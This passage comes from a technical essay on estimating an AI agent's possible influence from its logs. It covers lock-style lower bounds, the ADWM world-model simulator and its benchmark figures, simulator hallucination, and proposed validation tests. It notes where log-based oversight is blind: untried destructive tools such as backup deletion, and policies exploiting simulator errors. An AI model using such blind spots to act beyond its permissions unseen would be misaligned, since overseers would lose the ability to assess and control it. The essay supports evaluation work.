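Against such locks, the best passive log comes from choosing actions at random. With the workspace agent's two actions, random choice would get through ten stages once in 1,024 tasks. If the lock requires a script at every stage, the agent acting as it usually does would get through once in ten billion tasks. Xiao and colleagues prove that the bound holds even when the logging policy is already close to the best one and the aim is only to halve the remaining gap.

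The theorem's conditions limit what it implies for deployed agents. It concerns the hardest environment of a given size, and it assumes a logging policy that was fixed without knowledge of the environment and ignores earlier steps. Language-model agents usually know something about their tools and adapt during a task. In most software, unlike a combination lock, many sequences of commands also lead to the same result. If the number of states or the horizon stays small, learning from a log is feasible, and Xiao and colleagues show that a simple method based on counting transitions comes close to the bound.

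Their result is about finding a good policy, but the same construction applies to reachability. Suppose the last action deletes the backups in one environment and does nothing in the other. The highest achievable probability of losing the backups is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, yet almost every log would look the same in both. Companies deliberately build such locks when they require several approvals before a destructive command. If an agent never tries to get through them, its logs don't show whether it could.

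Longer tasks also widen the bounds. A policy that calls an untried tool in 5% of its decisions calls it at least once in 64% of tasks with 20 decisions. If a single call could cause the harm, the range for the chance of harm per task can be up to 64 percentage points wide. The satisfaction floor is easy to calculate for tasks of any length because it requires only a yes or no for each task an agent might have completed, but it gives only a lower limit.

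### Learned simulators

Learned simulators, or world models, also avoid multiplying weights, because the new agent produces its own sequences of actions inside them. The simplest simulator is a table of how often each action in each state led to each next state. For agents that read text, a neural network has to replace the table.

ADWM, the world model that Liu, Xiong and colleagues built, works as follows:

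1. An encoder turns each logged observation into 64 numbers. It learns together with the rest of the simulator, so that the numbers reflect how the environment behaves rather than how similar two texts look.
2. An adapter translates the 64 numbers into a form that the new agent can read, and the agent writes its next action.
3. A diffusion model produces the next observation. It starts with random numbers and removes the noise in 50 rounds, taking account of the history and the action.
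4. Two further networks predict the score and whether the task has ended. The process repeats for up to 30 steps, and the average over at least 32 simulated runs is the estimate.

In the third step, ADWM also favours simulated responses that lead to actions the new agent is likely to take. This adjustment is questionable because a real website's response doesn't depend on what a visitor will do later. Its effect would average out if the calculation divided the new agent's probabilities by those of the logging policy, but Liu, Xiong and colleagues omit the division because the logging probabilities are usually unknown. The adjustment does help with ranking, as the rank correlation on one benchmark fell from 0.90 to 0.30 without it. But a measure of influence has to separate the environment's responses from the agent's habits.

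The four benchmarks were HotpotQA (questions that require several searches), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (shopping on a simulated website). The logged tasks averaged between 6 and 30 steps. For policies that acted at random half the time, the ratio of a task's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Some doubly robust estimates reached 6 × 10²⁰ for a score that can't exceed 1.

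ADWM's mean rank correlation of 0.82 was far above that of any classical estimator, but the classical estimators barely worked here. The agents behind the logs always picked the most probable text, which leaves no real overlap. The researchers attribute some of the best classical estimator's high correlations to ties caused by rounding tiny numbers to zero. They didn't test weighting by state visits, so we don't know whether a simulator would have beaten that method.

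In most tests, the policies differed only in their share of random actions, which also made them easier to rank. Liu, Xiong and colleagues found that a standard estimator scored about 0.9 on every test because its formula makes the estimate fall as randomness rises. They corrected that estimator before the comparison, but the result shows that a high correlation on these tests requires little information about the environment. The correlations are also very uncertain with only five policies per test, and the 95% interval for one ALFWorld test ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The most informative test covered ten policies from two differently trained agents and gave a correlation of 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.00.

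When estimating influence, the size of the difference between scores matters more than their order. The drop in score when an agent's actions become entirely random roughly measures how much its choices matter.

| Test | True score, no random actions | Predicted score | True fall | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.100 | 0.144 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
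| ALFWorld, earlier agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.153 | 0.013 |
| ALFWorld, later agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.250 | 0.014 |
| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.041 | 0.026 |

Every predicted score is at least three times too high. The simulator was trained on each successful run five times, which may be part of the reason. Subtracting one predicted score from another removes much of this error in three of the tests, where the predicted fall is within about 45% of the true one. In ALFWorld, which had the longest tasks, the simulator missed more than 90% of the effect but still ranked the agents fairly well.

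An investigator with only a log would have trouble noticing such a failure. The usual check is how well a model predicts data it didn't train on, but Liu, Xiong and colleagues found no consistent relation between that measure and the accuracy of their estimates.

### Searching a simulator for influence

Unlike reweighting, a simulator can make predictions for any sequence of actions, but where the log has no examples, those predictions depend on how the model generalises. In the counting method of Xiao and colleagues, an action with no examples gets a transition probability of zero to every state. They note that a different default would hardly affect their theorem, but for the office agent the default would determine the predicted outcome for the backups. In most of its tests, ADWM uses a list of up to 256 actions that the logged agents executed, so an untried tool has no entry of its own.

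A neural network that accepts any text can give a convincing but wrong answer. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how such models make plausible but false predictions outside their training data and how later stages amplify early mistakes. If each simulated step has a 2% chance of permanently departing from reality, 55% of simulated tasks are still accurate after 30 steps, but only 2% after 200.

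Estimating possible influence also requires searching for the behaviour with the largest effect, and the search tends to select behaviours whose effects are overestimated. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 5% chance of causing an external change, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 15% on average, and with a million plans it will be about 20%. Estimated capacity has a similar upward bias, which more data or a second part of the log can correct, but neither helps with plans that lie outside the log.

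Robotics researchers have had this problem when training robots in learned simulators. *WoVR* (2026) warns that prediction errors accumulate over simulated runs and that the policy in training can exploit them. *HaWMPO* (2026) likewise describes policies that exploit a simulator's biases rather than learning actions that work in reality. According to *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a simulator with such weaknesses may still be useful for ranking policies over short horizons. That fits the ADWM results, but the same simulator could give a badly wrong estimate of the largest effect an agent could have.

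The estimate can also be too low. A simulator trained on logs in which nothing drastic happened may predict that nothing drastic can happen, and the search would then miss a real danger. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit. The search is more useful as a source of plans to try on a copy of the system. If a plan works there, the investigator has a lower limit that doesn't depend on the simulator. Liu, Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest ranking agents with a simulator, then using a small number of real runs to test the highest-ranked agents or those that are hardest to tell apart.

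### Comparing predicted with measured influence

Researchers can test how far to trust these methods by predicting an agent's possible influence from its log and then measuring it, in environments where both are feasible. The Tower of Hanoi would be a good first test. If an illegal command leaves the disks in place, an agent can get from any of the 81 arrangements to any other within 15 moves, so its capacity over 15 moves is exactly log₂ 81, or about 6.34 bits. Researchers could record an agent that avoids certain moves, give each method only the log, and compare its estimate or range with 6.34. Repeating this at several horizons, with more or fewer moves missing from the log, would show where each method fails.

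A second stage could use copies of office systems, where people can run any command and restore the system afterwards. Each method would have to output the most influential plan it found and a prediction of the plan's effect before anyone carried it out. The score should depend on the size of the prediction error as well as the ranking. For a large system, the measured value would be only the largest effect testers had managed to achieve, so a higher prediction wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

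Some of the systems should come in pairs that produce the same log but differ in what one untried tool does. If the tool destroys the backups in one system and does nothing in the other, any single estimate of the highest chance of losing them must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one system. A simulator built on a language model might still do well, because it could guess what the tool does from a name such as "delete_backups". Giving some of the tools misleading names would show how much of the simulator's accuracy came from the names rather than the log.
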